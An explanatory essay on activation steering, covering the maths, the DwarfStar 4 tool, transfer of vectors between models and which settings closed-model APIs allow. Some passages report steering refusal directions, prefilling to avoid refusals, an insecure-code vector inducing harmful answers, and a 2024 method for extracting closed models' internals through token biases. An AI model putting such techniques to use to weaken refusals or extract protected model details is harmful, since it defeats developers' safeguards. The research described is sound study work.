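# Why API users cannot steer frontier AI models, and when open-weights models became strong enough to steer

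## What steering is, and the claim that few people can use it

Steering changes what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the model's files as they are and does not require changing the user's question. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea in language processing to 2017, when researchers fixed the value of a single unit in a text generator to push its writing towards a chosen sentiment. Researchers now steer models routinely, but ChatGPT and its competitors do not let their users do so. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* (May 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that few people steer models because those who use a company's model over the internet cannot steer it, and the models they could have downloaded were until very recently too weak to be worth steering.

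### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Before the first layer, the model converts each token into a list of numbers, which the layers then update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each token has its own residual stream, which is a few hundred numbers long in a small model and up to tens of thousands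 in a large one.

A layer does two things to the stream. Its attention part copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, which is how a pronoun late in a sentence can pick up something about the name at the start. Its feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Both parts read the stream, compute a result and add that result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention result + feed-forward result

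Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it out. This makes steering possible, because later layers process numbers that a person adds in the same way as numbers that an earlier layer added.

After the last layer, the model converts the final stream into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

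p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the final stream, LN a rescaling of it, and W the table that converts streams into scores.

A toy model might have a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, "awful" and "lovely". Ignoring rescaling, the first number is the score for "awful" and the second is the score for "lovely". If the final stream is (2, 1), softmax gives "awful" a probability of 73% and "lovely" 27%.

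### Weights, activations and who holds them

That account involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes them as the strengths of the connections between the model's nodes, which the training procedure adjusts whenever the model makes mistakes. When training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer stores them in files. Activations are temporary numbers that the model computes from its weights and a particular input. In the two-word model, the rule that ties the first number to "awful" is a weight, and the 2 and the 1 are activations. A different prompt would change the activations but not the rule.

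People can copy, sell, steal or publish a model's weights, but its activations exist only in the memory of the machine running the model and are gone soon after it answers. To read or change activations, a person has to control the software that runs the model or have help from someone who does.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weights model, while a closed model's weights stay with its developer and the hosts it trusts. Most programmers reach a closed model through an API, an interface that sends text from their program to the model on someone else's computers and returns the model's output. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "open-weights" from "open source", since a developer can publish the weights without publishing the training data or training code. Steering a model requires its weights and a program that can run them, but not the data or code used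 to train it.

### Steering in one formula

Steering, or activation steering, means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The usual method adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream at a chosen layer. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) takes this as its basic case and writes it, in slightly fuller notation, as

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the stream as the model computed it, v is the steering vector, α is the strength, and h′ is what the remaining layers receive instead of h. The steering vector is a direction in activation space that represents a behaviour or concept. A positive α pushes the model towards it and a negative α pushes the model away. With α at zero the model runs as normal, so this run can serve as a control. In the steering experiment of *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the run at zero showed how far outputs drifted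 for reasons unrelated to the vector.

In the two-word model, let v be (−1, 1), which points away from "awful" and towards "lovely". Adding v at a strength of 1 changes the stream from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and flips the odds, so "lovely" has a probability of 73%. At a strength of 2, the stream becomes (0, 3) and "lovely" reaches 95%. At −1, it becomes (3, 0) and "awful" reaches 95%. The prompt and the weights are the same each time. A real intervention usually comes well before the last layer, so many layers still process the altered stream, which makes the effect harder to predict.

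Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) did this with real models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. Given the opening "I hate you because", the model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues picked this pair as the most compelling of the first three they generated, but it shows the kind of change that the formula describes. Other researchers scale or rotate activations instead of adding to them, which also counts as steering.

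Steering is easy to confuse with prompting and fine-tuning, which also change what a model does. Prompting changes the input, and it affects the activations only through the text: the user chooses the words, and the model's weights determine the activations that result. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves by training the model further on new examples. Ostermann and colleagues describe fine-tuning as reshaping a landscape, prompting as moving the model's starting point on it, and steering as deflecting the model's path across it. They also describe steering as easy to undo, because whoever applied a vector can remove it at once, whereas a full fine-tune is hard to reverse.

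Weight editing is closest to steering in its aim, since both try to make one specific change. Methods such as ROME and MEND make small, targeted changes to the weights to permanently alter knowledge stored in the model. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) contrasts these methods with steering vectors.

Editing a model's weights can sometimes have the same effect as steering it. Many steps in a model have the form Wh + b, where W is a table of weights, h is the step's input, and b, the bias, is a list of weights that the step adds whatever the input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a steering vector v at strength α gives Wh + b + αv, which is what the step would produce if its bias were b + αv. A person could therefore steer a model permanently by saving the altered bias in its files. This works only if the same vector is added at the same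 strength for every token. Turner and colleagues added theirs at only some positions in the text, which no fixed bias would reproduce. Steering is also easier to adjust, because turning it up, down or off means changing one number and leaves the original files intact. Still, anyone who may alter a model's weights can get much of what steering offers without changing activations directly.

### Goedecke's argument

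Goedecke traces his interest in steering to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model Claude that the company had steered until it brought every sentence back to the Golden Gate Bridge. He found it fascinating and a little unsettling, and wondered why nobody had turned steering into a product. Steering should allow a panel of sliders, such as one from terse to wordy and another from careful to fast, but neither ChatGPT nor Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has one.

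Part of Goedecke's answer is that steering is an unfortunately "middle class" idea. Large laboratories do not need it, because they can train their own models to behave differently instead of performing what he calls "awkward brain surgery mid-inference" (inference is running a model after it has been trained). Ordinary users cannot steer because they have only an API. That leaves a rather small group in the middle, people who have a model's weights but would rather not train it or cannot afford to. Goedecke is partly guessing about the laboratories. He says that Anthropic works on steering mainly for interpretability and safety "as far as I know", and in a footnote he asks readers inside the laboratories to write to him if they have tried and failed to make a model more capable by steering it.

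The part of his argument that concerns access comes down to five premises.

1. Steering a model requires internal access, which is the ability to read its activations, to change them, or both.
2. An API to a closed model gives its users no internal access.
3. An open-weights model gives internal access to anyone who can run it.
4. Until very recently, no open-weights model was strong enough to be worth steering.
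5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weights model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is strong enough.

The first two points imply that API users cannot steer closed models. The third and fourth explain why they did not steer other models instead. The fifth is the new development. The post was prompted by DwarfStar 4, a program that runs only this model and has steering built in.

Either half of the claim could be false while the other is true. If a developer let its customers apply steering vectors through an API, they could steer that developer's models, however weak the open ones were. If strong open-weights models had been available for years, API users would still be unable to steer frontier models, but something other than weakness would have to explain why so few people steered the open ones. Goedecke offers another explanation, that a well-written prompt usually achieves the same result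 with less effort, but he does not say how much each explanation contributes.

### "Cannot", "strong enough" and "recently"

Three expressions in the argument could each mean several things, and the verdict on it depends on which meaning one takes.

The claim that API users "cannot" steer closed models describes what companies currently offer, which they could change, rather than a technical impossibility. Goedecke writes that only OpenAI could "identify or expose" steering vectors for its model GPT-5.5, which implies that OpenAI could do so if it wished. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method needs a model that exposes its activations, and that "currently, APIs generally do not allow for this".

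Access to a model comes in degrees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes a scale of access for outside auditors that also applies to steering. Black-box, or text-only, access lets a person send inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens up everything, including weights and activations. Of the many levels in between, the closest to white-box is what the paper calls "de facto" white-box access, in which outsiders can run any process they like on the model through an intermediary but cannot copy its weights. Someone with that access could steer the model. A provider could also let customers change activations without seeing them, for example by letting them turn up a vector that its own staff had found. Those customers could steer in a limited way but could not look for new directions. The claim that API users "cannot" steer is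 therefore best read as "cannot with what providers now offer", and one has to check it for each provider.

"Strong enough" is vaguer still, because it doesn't say what the model should be strong enough to do. Turner and colleagues got their results on models as small as GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. That was strong enough for them because they only wanted to know whether the method worked. Goedecke has working engineers in mind, and the closest he comes to a test is that the model can "compete with at least the low end of frontier model agentic coding". Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given date, and agentic coding is programming in which the model writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help.

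That standard is relative. Its low end rises as the frontier advances, so an open-weights model could meet the standard one year and fail it the next without getting any worse. A fixed standard, such as a given score on a given set of programming tasks, would stay met once any open-weights model had met it.

Goedecke also conflates open models with local ones. He says that there had been no *open* models strong enough, and elsewhere praises V4-Flash as a *local* model, meaning one that engineers can run on their own machines. Engineers can download any open-weights model, but the largest need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. They can still steer these models by renting a cluster of processors.

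The meaning of "recently" depends on which models count. If any open-weights model counts, steering became worthwhile when the first strong one appeared, whatever hardware it needed. If the model must also fit on an engineer's own machine, the date is later, possibly much later. Goedecke names a model but doesn't give a date for the change.

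## What steering reads and writes inside a model

Steering a model involves finding a steering vector and then applying it, and the two steps need different access. Finding a vector usually requires reading the model's activations, and applying it requires changing them for as long as the model generates text. Some of the work in between needs no access to the model.

### Finding a vector

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. Writing them requires no access to the model. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) used 100 pairs of prompts for each of ten behaviours. For refusal, each pair consisted of a harmful request and a harmless one.

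The person then runs the model on every prompt and records its activations at a chosen layer. Most programs that run models discard these numbers, so recording them takes a hook, which is code inside the model's computation that reads or changes activations. Here the hook only reads them, and the model need not write an answer. Each token in a prompt has its own activations, and researchers differ over which ones to keep. Kim and Han kept those of the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, averaged over all the tokens in each prompt and then over the prompts, so that long prompts would not count for more than short ones.

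The rest is arithmetic, which anyone with the recorded numbers can do on any computer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average over one set of prompts − average over the other

Averaging matters because any two prompts differ in many small ways. If both sets cover the same topics, subtracting one average from the other largely cancels out the topics and leaves whatever differs consistently between the sets. Suppose a layer's activations were only two numbers long and averaged (5, 6) on prompts that ask for short answers and (2, 2) on prompts that ask for long ones. The difference, (3, 4), is the direction of short answers.

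Most researchers then normalise the vector, dividing it by its length so that its new length is 1. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). A strength of 2 then moves the activations the same distance whichever vector a person uses, although the effect on the text may still differ.

Researchers do not agree that this is the best method. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses a difference of means but says the best method is unsettled. It cites one paper that found such vectors better than other constructions and another that found a well-known version of them weaker than earlier work had suggested. Some alternatives need more access. Cao and colleagues ran the same prompts through an original model and a copy they had fine-tuned on insecure code, then subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. This requires being able to train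 the model as well as read its activations. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, look for directions in which a small change at one layer causes the largest change at a later layer. Their method takes about 15 runs of the model for each pair of layers.

### Applying it and checking for damage

People find the right layer and strength by trial, because no formula gives them. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* used four layers per model, mostly in the middle or later, and chose the layers and token positions after checking the success rates of several combinations. Kim and Han tried layers at intervals of an eighth of the model's depth and picked the one where different models agreed best. They then tested strengths of −5, −3, 0, 3 and 5. Testing a strength requires a hook that can write, because the model has to produce text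 with the change in place.

A writing hook has to run throughout the answer because the model computes new activations for each token. A 500-token answer usually takes about 500 edits at each steered layer. Some researchers edit only part of the text. Cao and colleagues, for example, changed activations for the whole prompt and a set number of tokens at the start of the answer.

Checking for damage requires only the steered model's text, but testing whether that text is fluent isn't enough. Cao and colleagues used their insecure-code vector to steer Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the model gave harmful answers to requests unrelated to code. As they raised the strength, the rate of coherent harmful answers rose and then fell, because at high strengths the text itself became incoherent. A fluency test alone would have missed the harm at moderate strengths.

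A vector can also work in the setting it was tuned for and fail elsewhere. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested writing-style vectors on summaries and emails. On both models tested, the vectors for second-person narration and for text organised under headers transferred poorly, while the vector for a tweet-like style had a stronger effect than before. More traits weakened in summaries than in emails. It therefore makes sense to test a vector on the task it will be used for, rather than on the prompts that produced it.

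Another check is to steer with a random direction of the same length. If that changes the behaviour as much as the chosen direction does, the result has little to do with what the chosen direction represents. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ran this control on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Adding the chosen direction raised the rate of the behaviour under study from 0% to 86%, while adding a random one had no effect.

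### A worked example: the verbosity vector in DwarfStar

DwarfStar 4, the program that prompted Goedecke's post, does all of this on one computer with at least 96 GB of memory. In his guide to the program, *DwarfStar 4*, the programmer antirez suggests using steering to make the model more or less wordy, or to stop a car rental company's chatbot from answering programming questions. He recommends steering as a much faster method than fine-tuning. He also suggests it to security researchers who want the model less willing to give advice that could help an attacker.

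The example that comes with the program controls the length of answers. It uses 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for a succinct answer and the other for a verbose one. Subtracting the verbose average from the succinct average gives a direction that points towards succinctness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers, and the program keeps a separate normalised direction of 4,096 numbers for each. The resulting file holds 176,128 four-byte numbers and takes up about 0.7 MB, compared with 81 GB for the compressed version of the model that the program runs on smaller machines.

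DS4's *Directional Steering*, the program's documentation for this feature, gives the rule as

y′ = y − s · d · (d · y)

Here y is the output of one part of a layer before the layer adds it to the residual stream, d is that layer's direction, and s is the scale, a number that the user sets. The dot product d · y is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. Because d has a length of 1, the dot product measures how much of d is already in y. The user can apply the rule to the output of the feed-forward part, the attention part or both.

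A positive scale removes the direction and a negative scale amplifies it, which is the reverse of what most people would expect. Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and y is (2, 1). Their dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. At a scale of 1, the rule subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) from y and gives (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of that with d is zero, so none of the direction remains. At a scale of −1, the rule adds (1.2, 1.6) to y and gives (3.2, 2.6), which contains twice as much of the direction as y did. At a scale of 0, y doesn't change.

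A scale of −1 should therefore shorten answers when applied to the succinctness direction, and a scale of 1 should lengthen them. The reported lengths are 67 words at −1, 136 at 0 and 140 at 1. Amplifying the direction cut the answer to about half its length, while removing it added only four words, which could easily be chance. Three lengths are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the model's ordinary answers already being fairly wordy, which would leave little succinctness to remove. If a user loads a steering file without setting a scale, DS4 applies a scale of 1 to the feed-forward outputs, so someone who loads this file hoping for short answers will get the ordinary long ones.

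Goedecke calls DwarfStar's steering "very rudimentary" and the verbosity example a toy, but the example contains the whole procedure. It gives the user a small file that works only with a program that can apply it.

### Adding a vector or rescaling what is there

DwarfStar's rule multiplies the amount of the direction d already present in the activations y by (1 − s), whereas the basic formula, h′ = h + αv, changes the activations by the same amount whatever they were before. People call DwarfStar's method projection steering because the dot product projects y onto d, and they call removal at a scale of 1 ablation.

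The table shows what each rule does to three outputs. Each number is the amount of the direction in the output, measured by the dot product.

| Before steering | Add 2d | Projection, scale −1 | Subtract 2d | Projection, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The two rules give the same result for an output that starts at 2, but not for others. Projection at a scale of 1 always leaves exactly zero, so it is the better tool for removing something. Subtracting a fixed vector removes the right amount only by chance, and otherwise removes too little or too much.

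Addition is better than projection for introducing a direction, because it works even when the model was not using that direction. Projection multiplies the component already present, so a component of zero stays zero. Amplifying by projection can also backfire. In the bottom row, the layer was writing against the direction, and a scale of −1 doubles that opposing component.

Removing a direction also differs from switching to the opposite behaviour. In the earlier example, the average activations were (5, 6) for short answers and (2, 2) for long ones. Their dot products with d are 7.8 and 2.8, so even the prompts for long answers produced activations containing some of the "short" direction. The difference-of-means method doesn't guarantee that the two dot products fall on opposite sides of zero.

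*From Behavior to Mechanism* used both rules on Llama. Adding the direction produced the behaviour where it had been absent, and ablating it on prompts where the behaviour arose naturally cut the rate by more than half. The two results support each other, since a direction that only worked when added might be one the model never uses by itself.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The usual method compares two sets of prompts, which a person may not have. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* gives the example of a model that deceives people. Researchers might not know any prompt that makes it reveal its deception, so they could not build the two sets.

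A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, offers another route. It is a second model that learns to split the first model's activations into features, which are patterns that each tend to go with one concept. The first half of an SAE converts the activations h into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. The second half uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

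h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Training adjusts both halves until the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones while only a few features are active at a time. Each d is a direction with as many entries as h, so a person can use it as a steering vector. Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude this way, by finding a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and holding it at a high value.

Building an SAE takes more work than subtracting two averages because it means training a whole model. The person has to record activations over a great deal of text, and the SAE can be very large. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, an SAE with 65,536 features has about 537 million weights and covers only one layer, while DwarfStar's file covers all 43 layers with 176,128 numbers. Someone then has to work out what the features stand for, typically by looking at the passages that activate each one most strongly.

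Once someone has trained and released an SAE, other people can search it for features without writing contrasting prompts, but it may not contain the feature they want. The same post cites one study in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned different features, and another in which SAEs trained on a chat model, using text from the base model's original training, did not capture the direction for refusal. With difference of means, the person at least chooses which behaviour to target.

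### Holding the weights and having a hook

With an SAE or a steering file made by someone else, users don't have to search for a vector themselves. But neither one changes the model's activations. Steering strictly requires a hook that changes them, and someone has to add it to the program running the model.

Someone who has the weights can add a hook, because they choose the program that runs the model and can alter it. Without the weights, a customer can steer only if the host installs a hook and lets them use it, as a few hosted services have done.

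*From Behavior to Mechanism* says that steering requires "weight access", which ruled out four of the six frontier models in its comparison. This accurately describes the study's limits, since none of those four came with a hook, but it is slightly too strong as a claim about steering in general. The study also shows that having a model's weights does not let someone steer every copy of that model. DeepSeek-R1 was among the six and its weights are public, but the study steered only Llama, the one open-weights model whose published weights matched the version it had tested.

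In DwarfStar, too, only the person who starts the program can steer the model. Its server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API, and antirez's list of what a client may send includes messages, tools, a length limit, a temperature and other sampling settings, but no steering file or scale. A colleague who connects over the network therefore can't steer the model, even though it is open and they could download it themselves.

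Someone with the weights can also apply the projection rule without a hook by changing a table of weights, just as they can change a bias instead of adding a vector. The last step of a feed-forward part multiplies its input by a table W, and replacing W with W − s · d(dᵀW) has the same effect as applying the rule to every token.

### Whether a vector found on one model works on another

Reading and writing are separate, but a vector found on one model does not work when its numbers are copied to another, for example from an open-weights model to a closed one. Later versions of *DwarfStar* also run GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 PRO, but a file of 43 lists of 4,096 numbers fits only a model with 43 layers of that width.

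Two models with the same dimensions would still use different coordinates. One might represent politeness as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1), so adding (1, 0) to the second would push it towards something other than politeness. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) explains why nothing forces the coordinates to match. If someone rotated all the activations at a layer and adjusted the later layers to compensate, the model would produce exactly the same text. The rotation a model ends up with depends on chance during training. A vector therefore needs translating before it can steer another model, and how much of its effect survives is an open question.

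Kim and Han translate directions between models using 300 ordinary prompts, which they call anchors. They run the anchors through each model and describe a direction by how closely it lines up with each anchor's activations. The resulting list of 300 numbers can be compared between models of any width. To steer a new model without running the contrasting prompts through it, they average the lists from several other models, then add together the new model's anchor activations, weighted by the averaged list.

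Researchers took a refusal direction from Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models and applied it to Mistral-7B. Raising the direction's strength from −5 to 5 increased the share of requests that Mistral refused by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to find the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other test sets. A random direction had almost no effect. But the method relies on models representing behaviours in similar ways, and not all of them did. Directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. All the models in the main comparison were small, with 7 to 14 billion weights.

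Murphy and Brostow tested vectors for single words across 17 language models, in 56 pairings of models from different families. For each pair, they fitted one rotation to map the vectors of 6,000 words from one model to the other, then tested it on 300 other words. They measured how closely the side effects of a translated vector matched those of the receiving model's own vector for the same word. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and by more than that of "carburetor". At middle layers, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.78. The best linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate, reached 0.85, so rotation alone achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation.

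The same approach worked between a model trained only on text and one that processes images. Murphy and Brostow took the "elephant" vector minus the "dog" vector from Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's internal representation of one half of an image of two dogs. Across many pairs of objects, the model's answers placed the new object in that half alone 92% of the time, compared with 100% for vectors taken from Qwen3-VL-2B itself. This is impressive, but naming an object is much simpler than refusing a request or writing tersely. The language models in their main tests also lacked the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

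A vector translated from another model usually works somewhat worse than a native one, computed in the receiving model itself. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) compared the two and found that native vectors did best in most settings and appeared to set an upper limit. Kim and Han found exceptions in which their averaged direction produced more refusals than Mistral's own. Averaging over several models may remove quirks that a direction from one model picks up from its examples.

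All three methods need internal access to the receiving model. Kim and Han record its activations on the anchors. Murphy and Brostow calculate how changes at one of its layers affect its output, which requires the weights or something close to them. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) proposes mapping the model's activations into a second model's coordinates, applying the second model's steering vector there, and mapping the resulting change back, which requires a live connection to the receiving model. With all three, someone must write the change into the receiving model while it runs. A person who gets only text from a closed model can find steering vectors on open models, but cannot use these methods to translate them for the closed model, and cannot apply them to it.

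## What an API to a closed model lets its users change

Some settings in closed models' APIs make a model terser, more predictable or more thorough, which are the kinds of change people want from steering. Most of these settings act on the text that goes into the model or the scores that come out, not on the computation in between. Fine-tuning does change that computation, but the provider carries it out.

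### The path of a request

An API request goes through six steps.

1. The user's program sends the provider a list of messages and some settings.
2. The provider's software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens.
3. The model runs on that sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
4. The software adjusts the scores and converts them into probabilities.
5. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and returns to step 3, until the answer is complete.
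6. The provider sends the answer back as text.

Steering happens within step 3. Users can choose the text before this step and, on some models, influence how the software then uses the scores to pick a token. Changing the scores also affects later runs of the model, but only by changing which words are added to the text.

### Settings that change what the model reads

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, calls the current version a developer message and describes it as instructions the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user". The software turns it into tokens like any other text, so it is a form of prompting. However well a prompt reproduces a steering vector's effects, it is a different kind of control, because no sentence is guaranteed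 to move the activations a chosen distance in one direction without changing anything else.

Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, developers used it to set the output format, skip preambles, avoid unwanted refusals and resume answers that had broken off. Prefilling is also a form of prompting, because the prefilled words enter the model as tokens. It can feel closer to steering than a system prompt does because the user controls part of the model's own output.

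Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much they write. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", and the company says lower effort can mean faster responses and fewer reasoning tokens. More reasoning can change the answer, since the model reads its own reasoning while writing the rest, but the setting doesn't let the user control the content of that reasoning. Anthropic recalibrated its effort levels for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking than on Claude Sonnet 5.

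OpenAI's API also has a verbosity setting that customers can set to low, medium or high. It is similar to the slider from terse to wordy that Goedecke wanted, and to the example that comes with DwarfStar. OpenAI documents what the setting does but not how it works. The company may add an instruction to the prompt, or it may have trained the model to respond to the setting. It could in principle add a steering vector of its own, though nothing in the documentation suggests this. Customers cannot add a similar setting for a trait of their own.

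OpenAI's feature called steering is a form of prompting. The company's *Mid-turn steering* describes a way to send the model further instructions while it is still working, such as asking for a smaller project plan. The software waits for the current piece of output to finish, then starts a new response that includes the extra message. The request accepts that message and two identifying fields, but not a vector.

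### Settings that act on the final scores

Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. In the two-word model, the scores for "awful" and "lovely" were 2 and 1, which gave "awful" a probability of 73%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4 and 2 and raises the probability of "awful" to 88%, while a temperature of 2 halves the scores and lowers it to 62%. "Awful" remains more likely than "lovely" at any temperature. Two related settings, top-p and top-k, discard unlikely tokens before the software picks one. A top-p of 0.1 keeps only the most likely tokens that together account for 10% of the probability.

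A token bias is more selective, because the user names tokens and gives each a number to add to its score. OpenAI accepts values from −100 to 100 and says the extremes should ban a token or force the model to use it. A user can also require output in a fixed format, which hosts usually enforce by excluding any token that would break the format. This has the same effect as giving those tokens a very large negative bias, with the set of excluded tokens recalculated at each position.

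A token bias can be exactly the same as steering if the steering comes at the very end. Adding αv to the final stream h changes the scores, ignoring rescaling, from Wh to

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The extra term, αWv, contains one number for each token in the vocabulary and doesn't depend on the text, so entering those numbers as token biases would produce the same scores. In the two-word model, adding the vector (−1, 1) to the final stream had the same effect as giving "awful" a bias of −1 and "lovely" a bias of 1.

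Biasing an output word and changing the stream can have different effects when layers still have to process the altered stream. Suppose one number in the stream, some layers before the end, represents the model's rating of a film, and its value is −0.5, which is mildly bad. The later layers turn this rating into a score for "good", but reverse its sign if the sentence contains "not". The score for "bad" is always the negative of the score for "good". An API user who wants favourable reviews could give "good" a bias of 2, while someone with internal access could add 1 to the rating. The table shows the resulting probability of "good" as the next word.

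| Text so far | Unaltered | Bias of 2 on "good" | Opinion raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was" | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| "The film was not" | 73% | 95% | 27% |

Both methods work on the first sentence. On the second, the bias makes "not good" almost certain, so the review gets harsher. Raising the opinion instead makes "not bad" the more likely ending, because the later layers compute which word expresses a good opinion in that sentence. A bias promotes a word regardless of its meaning in context, so it cannot promote a concept that requires different words in different contexts.

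A user could get round this by requesting one token at a time and setting new biases for each. But in practice they would need a second model to read the text so far and decide which words to favour, and they still couldn't access the closed model's own representation of the concept.

### Log-probabilities and what they revealed in 2024

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a candidate next token. On models that support them, OpenAI's API returns log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. Reading them doesn't affect the model's output, but it gives users information that the text doesn't, such as how likely another word was.

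In 2024, researchers showed that a model's token scores also reveal something about its internal structure. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, the final stream. Suppose a model has a stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words, and the third word's score is always the sum of the other two. The scores might be (2, 1, 3) for one prompt, (0, 3, 3) for another and (1, −1, 0) for a third. Someone who saw only the scores would soon notice the pattern and conclude that the model computed all three from two numbers. Real models have vocabularies far larger than their streams, so their scores follow the same kind of pattern.

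The APIs returned only a few log-probabilities at a time, but users could collect the rest by biasing tokens. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their scores. A user could add a bias of 20 to an unlikely token's score to bring it into the returned list, then subtract the 20 afterward. If the biased token came out 14 above an unbiased reference token, its real score was 6 below the reference token's. By repeating this over many tokens and prompts, researchers found the width of some closed models' streams. They also recovered the table W that converts the final stream into scores, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Providers responded by restricting token biases and log-probabilities, especially in combination.

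These results mean that, strictly speaking, APIs did give some internal access at the time. A user who had the table could calculate the final stream from a list of scores, in the same unknown coordinates. That was a form of reading activations, and token biases were a form of writing them. But both worked only after the last layer, where steering can do no more than a token bias, and neither gave access to the earlier layers that researchers usually steer.

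### What the newest models still accept

OpenAI and Anthropic have both removed settings from their newest models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove these settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, so their users can apparently still get log-probabilities by turning reasoning off. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, does not mention restoring any of these settings.

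The restriction on log-probabilities is older than GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but reported that GPT-5.1 returned some anyway. An API's behavior can therefore differ from what its error messages suggest.

Support for token biases is less clear. OpenAI still lists them in its API reference, but warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting and does not specify which models accept token biases. OpenAI does not include them among the settings it tells developers to remove for GPT-6.

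Anthropic has restricted in stages which sampling settings users can change. With Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August 2025, users could set temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). The next change came with Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, when requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k began to fail, according to *Claude Opus 4.7* by the developer Jangwook Kim. On Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rejects non-default values for these settings.

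The API for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is stricter. It returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k, prefills the answer, fixes a thinking budget, uses the old method of turning thinking off, or forces the model to use a tool. Prefilling still works on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not on Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 or any Sonnet model from 4.6 onward. Sonnet 5.5 also returns empty reasoning blocks by default, and users who ask for the reasoning get only a summary.

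The table sets out the position for one recent model from each company, as of late November 2026.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| System or developer message | Yes | Yes |
| Prefilled answer | No such setting listed | No |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, except "none" | Yes, five levels |
| Temperature and top-p | Default only | No |
| Token biases | Unclear | Not mentioned |
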